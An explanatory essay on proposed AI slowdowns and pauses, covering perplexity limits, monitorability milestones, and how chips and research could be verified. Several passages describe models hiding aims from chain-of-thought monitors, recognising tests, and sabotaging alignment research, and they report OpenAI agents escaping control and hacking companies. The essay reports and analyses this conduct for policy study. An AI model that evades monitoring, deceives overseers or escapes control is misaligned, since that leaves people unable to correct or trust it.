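OpenAI has tried to find a number developers could use to decide when to slow down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes that companies set shared limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers give the model text it was not trained on and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign to get the log-perplexity, then undo the logarithm to get the perplexity.

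Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1 and a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI reports log-perplexities measured on its internal code. The third column below converts them into perplexities, assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice.

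| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Next expected range | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

Pachocki says that small improvements in prediction have brought large new abilities, and that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He doesn't know what models will be able to do in the next range, and says that OpenAI may not be testing for it today. This is a reason to base a limit on the score instead of on a named dangerous ability. Developers who can't predict what will appear at 0.69 can still agree not to reach that score until they are better prepared.

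He thinks the need is urgent because AI might soon improve pretraining. OpenAI's researchers watched a single model solve one open math problem after another, and he believes a similar series of discoveries in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but probably not fast enough to keep up.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure, because a company that finds a more efficient way to train a model will get a better score without using more chips. But as Pachocki acknowledges, it has a major weakness, because reasoning step by step greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI made most of its progress in those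 years through reasoning and other training after the pretraining stage. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. OpenAI does propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and this history suggests that a limit would have to rely heavily on those others.

Companies are also hard to compare because they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. This seems easier to solve. Microsoft tested one of its models on OpenAI's data, dividing the text in the same way, and reported a log-perplexity of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a common test set, and somebody would have to keep it out of their training data.

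Some text is unpredictable even in principle, so no model can reach a log-perplexity of zero, and nobody knows the lowest possible score. Pachocki expects that as models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in the score will bring larger leaps in intelligence. If so, evenly spaced limits on log-perplexity would allow increasingly large leaps between checks.

### What would raise OpenAI's limit

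OpenAI makes evidence relevant to deception more central than Amodei does. Pachocki wants developers to stay below an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, say that the condition for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing.

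Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another AI system reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and looks for signs of trouble. If a model planned to plant a back door, the plan might appear in that reasoning even if the finished code looked harmless. Brockman has said that this monitoring may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Pachocki therefore gives developing a successor to these monitors as an example of a suitable milestone.

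Monitorability is a more practical condition than honesty because developers would only have to show that they could catch a model acting on hidden aims, not prove that it had none. Researchers can also measure progress, for instance by training models to misbehave secretly and counting how many the monitor catches.

But the measurements would come from models below the limit, and developers would use them to justify building models above it. Pachocki himself expects that in the next range of scores, above the limit, the main methods of checking alignment will degrade further and models will become better at recognising when they are being tested or trained. A monitor could therefore reach its milestone on every existing model and still fail on the first model built above the limit.

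Pachocki proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate such models and have critics attack their safety cases before the models are first used. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.) This would help because it requires fresh evidence about the new model itself. It would also be wise to bring the limit back down if that evidence were bad, which is harder once a company has paid for the training run.

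The proposal is still an outline. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki sets no first limit or date, and UA.News notes that he does not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, companies with a strong incentive to continue would decide among themselves whether they had reached the milestone.

### The cap on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman also propose limiting how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, in case people could not control it. Better monitoring alone would not remove this limit, which could rise as confidence in safety methods grows and as humans become more capable.

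A perfectly aligned system would presumably let people correct it if they wanted to, so it is not entirely clear why it would be beyond control. A plausible worry is that people would approve its recommendations without understanding them, until their approval meant very little. They would then have lost control over their future in an important sense, even though nobody had deceived them.

Altman says monitorability and alignment will limit progress for now, but society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). A convincing solution to deception could therefore get developers past the first limit and raise the cap on AI's intelligence, but it could not by itself show that the cap should be removed. Altman calls the cap "a high-level idea" whose details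 will matter a lot. One missing detail is how to measure how much smarter than a person a system is, which perplexity does not show.

### A five-year stop in the middle

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, combines a slowdown with a pause. In the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, with inspections to check compliance. Development pauses in 2035, when AI matches top human experts, and restarts in 2040. The pause is far longer than anything Amodei suggests, but unlike the Scher draft, the plan lets developers go well beyond today's models before pausing.

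The level of top human experts is an attractive point at which to pause AI development. Society could spend five years using AI as capable as its best doctors and engineers, and much of what people hope to gain from AI would not require anything stronger. The same systems could also work on alignment, in far greater numbers than human researchers. Scher and colleagues doubt that a system can be strong enough to solve alignment and still weak enough to be safe. A pause at this level depends on such systems being possible, and on people recognising the level when they reach it.

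Deception matters at two points in such a plan. During the pause, researchers need to know whether expert-level systems are sabotaging the alignment research they produce, because a flawed result could look convincing to the humans checking it. Before the restart, researchers need reason to believe that their methods will work on systems stronger than any human expert. Being able to detect sabotage would make this much easier, since people could trust far more of the research, but it would not be enough to show that the methods will work on those stronger systems.

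A restart date cannot settle when to resume either. If researchers announced in 2036 that they had solved deception, both governments would face pressure to resume early. If researchers had still not solved it by 2040, governments that had planned a five-year stop would have to extend it or risk resuming. Lifland's own standard, that people should know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely before anyone builds them, would favour extending the stop.

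## The case against pausing

Opponents of a pause argue that it is infeasible, because nobody could get all the relevant countries and companies to stop, or that it is undesirable, so people should refuse one even if every rival agreed to it. They often make both claims in the same sentence. Better inspections or diplomacy could answer only the first claim. Amodei makes both, but only one of his three reasons, the worry about authoritarian states, bears on feasibility, and only if those states would refuse to join.

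### Rivals will not stop

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, quotes the remark and points out that it depends on China refusing to pause. If China agreed to stop, Bessent might or might not change his mind. He said on the same day that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away from the United States in AI, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

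President Trump's objection is less about feasibility than about keeping America ahead of China. A day after Amodei's September essay, he said that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Later that month he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Someone who believes that the winner takes everything and that his own country is ahead has a reason to refuse even a pause that China would accept.

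Beijing reacted angrily to the essay, which had called for continued US restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook. But both were responding to a plan that combined slowing AI development with containing China, so their reaction is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer to stop on equal terms. Chinese state television had already suggested two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. The two countries would have to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States would have to show that its rules also applied to its own companies.

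China may have reasons to refuse a slowdown anyway. An opinion article in The Brussels Times argues that China is closing the gap in advanced models and adding electricity generation much faster than America, so a slowdown now would limit China just as its advantages begin to matter. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of limit. Slowing both countries by the same proportion would preserve the American lead, and Beijing can reasonably suspect that this is the purpose. If both countries instead had to stop at the same capability level, Chinese companies could keep going until they reached it, which would eliminate the lead. Each government therefore has a reason to oppose the kind of limit the other would accept more easily.

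The think tank replies that the two governments don't need to trust each other, because each has a selfish reason to avoid losing control of AI. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI that caused chaos across China, wherever it was built, would threaten that power. Beijing probably worries most about an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors. That gives China a good reason to want America to slow down, but a weaker reason to slow down itself, unless America would do so only if China did too.

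The two governments have at least kept talking. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and in November Bessent said he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that President Xi told Trump on 19 November that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips. Cooperation on incidents and testing falls well short of an agreement to slow down, and Xi did not agree to one at the September summit.

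*US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reported in May that Bessent had also said the two countries could have useful talks about AI because America was ahead. If he is right, racing to stay ahead may preserve the chance of an agreement, but waiting to seek one is risky because the lead may not last.

**Why I Think Pause is Impossible**, an online essay, makes a more formal argument that no agreement could hold. Countries keep many agreements because they expect to deal with one another again, and cheating now would lose them cooperation later. Under game theory's folk theorem, this deterrent can keep cooperation stable if the players care enough about the future. The essay argues that superintelligence would remove the deterrent, because the first country to build it might become too powerful for anyone to punish. A country might also cheat secretly, since research leading to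 superintelligence can look like ordinary AI development or even safety research.

The essay then compares regrets, the difference between what a country gets and what it would have got by making the best choice. A country that pauses while its rival secretly builds superintelligence could lose its independence for good, whereas one that cheats and gets caught might suffer sanctions or a military strike, which the essay treats as a limited loss. A government trying to minimize its worst possible regret would therefore cheat.

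The main problem with this comparison, as a commenter on the essay points out, is that the cheat might build a misaligned superintelligence and lose everything too. The worst result of cheating is then extinction rather than sanctions, so the argument no longer clearly favours cheating. The author accepts that this makes cheating a gamble, but replies that a pause would still encourage the most reckless people to cheat. This is a serious difficulty, because a pause has to hold against whichever capable government is least worried about AI, and that government would not be much deterred by a danger it didn't believe in. The commenter's answer is to limit advanced chip factories and giant data centres, which would make cheating difficult as well as dangerous.

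### Progress might jump when the pause ends

Halting training does not automatically stop people from making chips or thinking of better algorithms. Suppose the compute developers can afford for their largest training run doubles each year, and better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as useful each year, roughly the rate that Scher and colleagues cite. Effective compute then grows sixfold a year. Without a pause, developers train a model with 6 times today's effective compute after one year and one with 36 times after two.

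Suppose governments ban larger training runs for two years but don't restrict chips or research. Nobody trains the 6-times model on schedule, and when the ban ends, a developer can go straight to the 36-times model. If the danger begins with the 6-times model, the ban delays it by a year. If it begins with the 36-times model, the ban doesn't delay it, and people lose a year of experience with the 6-times model.

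Chips would probably keep accumulating, because people would buy them to run existing models. In September, Hock Tan, chief executive of the chip company Broadcom, predicted strong demand for computing as AI moves from training into commercial use, according to *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (Asianet Newsable, 2026). Algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers couldn't test their ideas in large experiments. If the yearly gain from algorithms fell from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, the jump after two years would be 9-fold instead of 36-fold.

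Governments could avoid most of the jump by raising the limit gradually. They might allow a sixfold increase, wait for researchers to study the result, and then allow another. They could also restrict chip production and research during the pause, as the Scher draft does, though that makes the pause more expensive and more intrusive. The objection is strong against a short ban with no plan for ending it, but much weaker against a halt with a gradual restart. However, a gradual restart requires the agreement to hold when everyone is about to be allowed to race again, and it may be most fragile then.

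### Alignment researchers need models to study

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that alignment research makes progress when researchers test their ideas on capable models, and that a pause would leave them theorising about systems they couldn't examine. On this view, a pause would be harmful even if every country kept to it.

Amodei agrees that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little about aligning advanced AI. He says that using the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". But he thinks the same reasoning now favours slowing down, because researchers have a great deal of bad behaviour to study before the next generation of models arrives, and little time to do it. The agents that escaped from OpenAI in July sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and Anthropic and other companies have had similar,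 less severe incidents.

Now that these models exist, much of Belrose's argument depends on timing. A halt in 2023 might have left researchers with too little to work on, but they now have plenty for a halt of a year or two. The argument still counts against a decades-long halt, because researchers would eventually learn most of what they could from today's models and still not know how much of it applied to stronger ones. Nobody knows how soon that would happen, but it seems unlikely within a couple of years.

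### Delay costs lives and growth

People who expect AI to cure diseases have a reason to want it soon. Amodei cites his father's case and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Others stress economic growth. Many economic models imply that if AI could do most human work, people would become several times richer, perhaps much more, so each year of delay would keep many people poorer than they needed to be.

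However, the loss from delayed progress would start small if people could keep finding new uses for existing models during a halt, as the Scher draft would allow. A catastrophe would also kill the patients whom faster progress is meant to save.

How much delay is acceptable depends partly on whose lives count. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once argued that a delay of over 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point. His conclusion assumes that people who might live in the distant future matter as much as people alive now, and that a civilisation twice as large is twice as valuable. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should accept less delay, but could still want a pause, because an AI disaster could kill those people too.

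### Enforcing a halt could itself be dangerous

Matthew Barnett, another opponent in the 2023 debate, worried mainly about a pause with no end date. Because training a powerful model keeps getting cheaper, the police would have to watch more and more people to enforce it. He suggested that developers might eventually need only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train a human-level AI, which cost around $1 million at the time. Stopping better algorithms would mean policing ideas that a researcher could publish in a paper.

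Any country that broke the ban could also become very rich. Governments have not eliminated tax havens, even though countries gain much less by defying the rest of the world in that way. Barnett concluded that a halt lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a world government with the powers of a police state. He recognised that readers could take this as a reason to think such a halt is impossible, or as a warning about what it would require.

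Barnett also thought that a temporary pause could easily become permanent. Germany's government suspended nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima disaster in 2011, and the suspension became part of a plan to abandon nuclear power. But biologists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Barnett expected an AI pause to become permanent, as Germany's had, because no one had a way to prove that a new system was not hiding its intentions. People might also keep extending the pause if they saw that progress would jump when it ended.

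One reply in that debate was that voters and governments would abandon a pause before they accepted a police state. This seems right, at least for democracies. If so, a very long pause is less likely to lead to tyranny, but it would probably collapse. A pause of a few years would need less surveillance, because inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and large data centres instead of watching everybody with a computer. Barnett was unsure about brief pauses. He agreed that even a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he didn't think anyone had shown that a catastrophe was imminent. He had more sympathy for licences and compulsory liability insurance.

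Some critics have the same worry about milder rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei's November essay discusses aligning AI for pages but never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it down, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A regulator could make bad decisions or use its power against political enemies. Courts and legislatures can restrain a national regulator, but it would be much harder to build similar restraints into a worldwide body that had to act quickly against secret projects.

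### Rules could protect the leading companies

Regulatory capture happens when a company gets a regulator to serve the company's interests. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* reports that Bessent told a congressional committee that large AI laboratories must not have regulatory capture "because that will stop innovation". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking it by frightening people. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that he compares plans for a federal body that tests models before release to "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where American drivers queue for licences.

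Jack Dorsey, head of the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations of AI models but opposes limits that the leading laboratories negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, called pacing "a ninja move" and suggested that it could be both a safety effort and a commercial strategy.

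Whether a rule helps the leading companies depends on what it does. Rules that require expensive testing and many lawyers favour large companies, because small rivals might be unable to afford them. A cap on capabilities mostly hurts whoever is in front, since everyone else can keep improving until they reach it. A full halt would therefore be an odd way for a leading company to protect its lead, though the company might welcome relief from spending so much on its next model. The accusation that companies support regulation to protect their lead fits Amodei's gradual pacing better than it fits the Scher draft, especially if the laboratories write the rules.

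Dorsey's position contains much of the answer. Independent people can set the limits, and small developers can be exempt until their models become dangerous. A company can also profit from a true warning. Some opponents of a slowdown have interests of their own, as critics note in Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Fight Splits the Industry in Two Camps*. Nvidia sells chips that a slowdown might leave unsold, and its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, argued against new laws.

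### People who doubt the danger

Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still make the objections so far. Other people oppose a pause because they don't believe AI is that dangerous, or think companies will deal with the danger anyway. Trump has called fears that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Huang says models are complicated but ordinary software, which engineers can control with tools they already have. He told companies to "run as fast as you can", but to stop if they thought a product was out of control, according to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*.

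Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, thinks competition will push companies towards safety, because customers will choose AI they can trust and companies will be liable for harm. He says Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns without needing an industry-wide agreement. These incentives are real, but they work best when customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one, and a scheming model would look safe. They also work less well when the victims did not choose the product, as with the companies that OpenAI's agents hacked in July. Liability helps with this, but no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

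In May 2025 Sacks took a more moderate view, saying that losing control of AI was a legitimate worry but that people had hyped it "to a level that there's simply no evidence for". This is harder to maintain after the July incident, in which OpenAI lost control of its agents for a while. The incident is weaker evidence against doubts about deception in particular. Barnett accepted in 2023 that a model might hide its aims, but saw no strong reason to expect its motives to go wrong in new situations when its other abilities carried over well. The OpenAI agents' behavior is some evidence against relying on motives to carry over too, even though the agents broke the rules openly.

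George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, accepts that some models are dangerous but thinks the genie is "out of the bottle". Slowing the development of new models will not remove the existing ones that are capable of dangerous behaviour, including some that anyone can download. But that is hardly a reason to add more capable ones before people have learned to defend themselves.

If a laboratory announced that it had solved deception, most of these opponents would have no reason to change their minds about a pause. Trump, Huang and Zuckerberg opposed one for other reasons. But they would have a new argument to use on people who had been more worried than they were.

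### If deception seemed solved

Some objections to a pause would weaken if deception were judged solved first. Barnett expected a pause to last indefinitely largely because nobody could show that a system was not hiding its intentions, so a trusted test would give governments a way to end it. Researchers would lose less by being cut off from new models if the problem they most needed those models for was already solved. A jump in capabilities would also be somewhat less frightening if developers could reliably check a new model's aims.

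If deception were judged solved, delay would become harder to defend, because each extra year would add less safety while the sick and the poor waited just as long for AI's benefits. Suspicion of the leading companies would probably grow too. If Anthropic or OpenAI still wanted limits after saying that deception was solved, critics would ask whether the remaining reasons were commercial, and they would have a strong case if one company owned the only approved test.

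The objection that rivals will not stop could strengthen more than any other. Suppose each of two countries assigns 50 points to a world in which both pause, 100 to being first to a superintelligence it can control, and 0 to being beaten to one. If anyone loses control of a superintelligence, both countries get −1,000. If both race, each is equally likely to win. These invented numbers illustrate how a safer technology can make a pause harder to keep. The table gives the average result for one country.

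| What the countries do | If the chance of losing control is 10 per cent | If the chance is 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | −10 | 89 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −100 | −10 |
| Both race | −55 | 39.5 |

When the chance of losing control is 10 per cent, a country that expects its rival to pause does best by pausing too, so the two governments mainly need to reassure each other that they will pause. When the chance is 1 per cent, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race. In that case, only inspections and penalties could make both countries keep to an agreement.

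Governments act on the risk they perceive, but their payoffs depend on the actual risk. If both believed that a solution to deception had cut the risk to 1 per cent when it was still 10 per cent, both would race because the expected payoff appeared to be 39.5 points, when it was actually −55.

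## Whether an agreement could be verified and kept

A country that would gain by secretly breaking an agreement may still keep it if it expects the other side to find out in time to respond. Inspections also have to cost less than the agreement is worth, or neither government will pay for them.

MIRI researchers Scher and Thiergart surveyed verification methods in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They concluded that governments could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even quite soon, if they were determined to and the inspected countries gave some help, although most of the methods still needed years of development.

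### Counting the chips

Inspectors would start with the chips, because a large model needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Each country would declare how many chips it had and where they were. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. Other inspectors would watch the chip factories so that new chips were registered immediately.

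Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to looking for data centres because developers are getting better at distributed training, in which many sites work on one model. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but distributed training could let a government spread one enormous training run across dozens of ordinary-looking buildings. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same trend in inference, which means running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. As operators split inference between sites and countries, no single site has to be large enough to attract attention.

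Companies that bought chips before the agreement should have left records of the purchases. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment normally reports it to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large tax saving. Such records are less useful for tracing a government's chips, because a government doesn't need the tax saving and can hide its own records.

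Chips might eventually report where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. The delay would show the farthest a chip could be from each server. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its signal, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light. The chip would sign its replies with a secret key. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be elsewhere, so this method probably requires chips that resist tampering better than existing ones do.

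As training becomes more efficient, inspectors would have to register smaller and smaller clusters, of which there are many more.

### Telling training from ordinary use

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out what the chips are being used for. A data centre serving a popular chatbot may contain the same hardware as one training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that measurements such as power use would reliably distinguish the two if a government tried to disguise one as the other.

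A more promising method resembles an audit, in which the owner declares what every chip has been used for. Inspectors choose some of the declared jobs, rerun them in a data centre that both countries trust, and compare the results. If permitted work accounts for nearly all the chips' time, too little remains for a secret training run.

How much chip time inspectors must account for depends on what the agreement forbids. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of that size takes at least about 280,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. A data centre with 10,000 of them provides about 7.3 million chip-hours a month, so the run would use as little as 4 per cent of that total. An inspector who accounted for 95 per cent of the chips' time could miss it.

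Training a frontier model is much harder to hide. Fithian says that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 frontier model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. That is at least 290 million chip-hours, which would occupy all of the smaller data centre for over three years. A ban on going beyond today's frontier is therefore far easier to enforce than a ban on training models well below it.

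But the advantage may not last. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, then in five years a model as capable as Astra will take about 1.2 million chip-hours to train. The smaller data centre could train it in five days.

Inspectors could also slow the connections between groups of chips, for example by letting 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but allowing very little data in or out of the group. Each group could still run a model, because answering questions mostly requires receiving and sending text, which takes very little capacity. But thousands of groups couldn't efficiently train a model together, because chips training the same model constantly exchange large numbers of adjustments to its weights. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only minor changes to existing technology, and owners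 wouldn't have to show anyone their code. The restriction would become less effective if researchers invented training methods that needed less communication.

A more ambitious method would attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could save samples of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job and control which other chips the AI chip could connect to. A protective enclosure could destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips. In autumn 2026, Fithian still described verification tools as under development.

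### Why research is harder to check

The Scher draft would restrict research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how to check that people are complying, though Scher remains unsure how easy this would be.

An agreement would be hard to verify partly because some AI research needs so little equipment. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developing about half of them took fewer than eight H100 chips or their equivalent. The draft treaty would leave clusters more than twice that size unregistered, and Scher knows of no method that could find every such cluster.

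Other facts would help inspectors. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations show their full value only at scale. A secret group that wanted to reach the frontier would therefore need more chips, which would make it easier to notice. Inspectors would also have few people to watch, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and most of them would probably stop if the work became a crime. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative.

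He lists 28 possible methods and expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering to work best against secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and offer asylum to informants and their families. The agreement could also let inspectors search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes such a right, but no country has used it, perhaps because using it means publicly accusing another government.

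Companies that declare their work would be easier to check. AI systems could read their code and experiment records and alert human inspectors only to likely violations, which would protect trade secrets. Scher also suggests examining every training run on registered chips for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but it couldn't run that algorithm in a registered data centre without revealing it. The laboratory could still run the algorithm in a secret data centre, and Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

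Secret projects become a bigger problem as AI takes over research. A secret project now needs rare experts as well as chips, and those experts can defect or reveal the project. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a good enough model. Models are easy to copy, and a project without human experts is less likely to be exposed.

Deception affects inspections too. An AI that reviews code for violations has to be honest about what it finds, and a model that can tell when it is being tested might hide that somebody has secretly improved it. Developers might also train models to refuse to help anyone break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart thought this was probably feasible for 2024 models after a few years' work, but might be about as hard as alignment for future models. A real solution to deception would make a pause easier to verify, but it would also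 give governments one less reason to want a pause. If governments wrongly believed deception was solved, they might rely on untrustworthy systems to catch violations.

The table separates methods that governments could start using fairly soon from those that need more development.

| Task | Possible fairly soon, given access | Needs more development |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Visits, counts, cameras, purchase records | Chips that securely report their location |
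| Showing that a data centre is not training | Slower connections between groups of chips | Repeating jobs in a data centre both sides trust; secure processors attached to chips |
| Confirming that testers have the same model the company uses | Basic checks using security features of Nvidia chips | Checks that could withstand a hostile government |
| Finding secret projects | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering | Reliable lie detection |
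| Checking research | Resident auditors, signed declarations by staff | Automatic monitoring of experiments on chips |

Giving inspectors access to data centres can often reduce the need for new verification technology. If a government lets foreign inspectors in, verification can begin with little more than cameras and a list of serial numbers. Otherwise, it has to wait for engineers to invent a less intrusive method. The think tank IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials use their existing dialogue on AI to start preparing.

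### Plan A's inspections and the hardwired pause

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year pause, combines several of these methods. As the economist Li Gan (2026) summarises it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent.

Transparency would make it harder to disguise forbidden research. It would also give any secret laboratory everyone else's discoveries, so inspectors would have to be better at finding secret chips. Plan A at least leaves six years to prepare between the agreement and the pause, but a pause that began in a crisis would have to rely mostly on the middle column of the table.

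In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause, which would build the restriction into the chips. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that these chips would run existing models efficiently but restrict certain operations that training requires. The chips could also block any model that had not passed a safety standard.

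One way to make such a chip is to build a particular model's weights into its circuits. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a company called Taalas already does this, and its chips run roughly ten times as fast as ordinary graphics processors. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English, that these chips are less attractive at present because frontier models are replaced so quickly. The model built into a chip will be out of date in months, and a pause would remove much of that drawback.

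The plan depends on how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, supplies all the most advanced machines for printing them and relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A single machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a government would struggle to obtain one secretly.

Chips already in use are a harder problem. Owners would retire them once factories had produced enough replacements. Until then, inspectors would have to register the old chips and make sure nobody trained AI on them, using the same unfinished tools that any other agreement would need. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that the pause might fail if the count of existing chips isn't complete enough.

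They think it could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If the number of chips needed to match Astra fell threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years and two in ten. Even if the pause slowed research and the number fell only 1.5-fold a year, the run would need only about 1,700 chips after ten years. Someone who had hidden a tiny fraction of the old chips could then train a model like Astra, so a ten-year hardwired pause would probably need restrictions on research as well.

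Fast inference could make this worse. Existing models already speed up AI research, and on faster chips they could search for better algorithms more quickly. Holliday is right that neither people nor models could practically train a successor on inference-only chips, but the new algorithms would work on any hidden training chips. Governments could refuse to approve models that are good at AI research, but people would then have to give up their best models.

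The hardwired pause would still be much better than counting chips alone, because the world's stock of training chips would stop growing. If the stock kept growing, a country that cheated late in a pause could catch up much faster than one that cheated early.

### How long a cheat would need

In arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to build a weapon after deciding to break an agreement. The forum post *AI Breakout Time* proposes designing an AI pause around this idea and cites the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent. It attributes the deal's collapse mainly to international and domestic politics rather than to the deal's design. This is a fair defence of the design, but politics could also end an AI agreement.

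Gan models how breakout time changes during a pause. In the model, a leading country is six months ahead of a follower, which advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from what the leader has already done. If the leader halts, the follower takes longer than six months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as it gets closer.

In a simplified version of the calculation, the gap is 100 points. A follower that has been keeping pace gains 16.7 points a month, 13.3 from diffusion and 3.4 from its own research. Once it has closed half the gap, diffusion adds only about 6.7 points a month. Near the end, almost all its progress comes from its own research. The follower therefore takes about 12 months to close the gap, compared with six at its original speed.

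Gan assumes the 12-month figure, which comes from the AI Futures Project, and works backwards to find how much the follower must depend on diffusion for it to be right. In the full model, where research accelerates over time, diffusion must account for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress.

If both countries pause and the follower later cheats, the gap is the same as before, but both have kept acquiring chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only once a year because twice as many chips produce less than twice as much progress. A secret project that starts two years into the pause can therefore do its own research four times as fast as one that starts immediately, and it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

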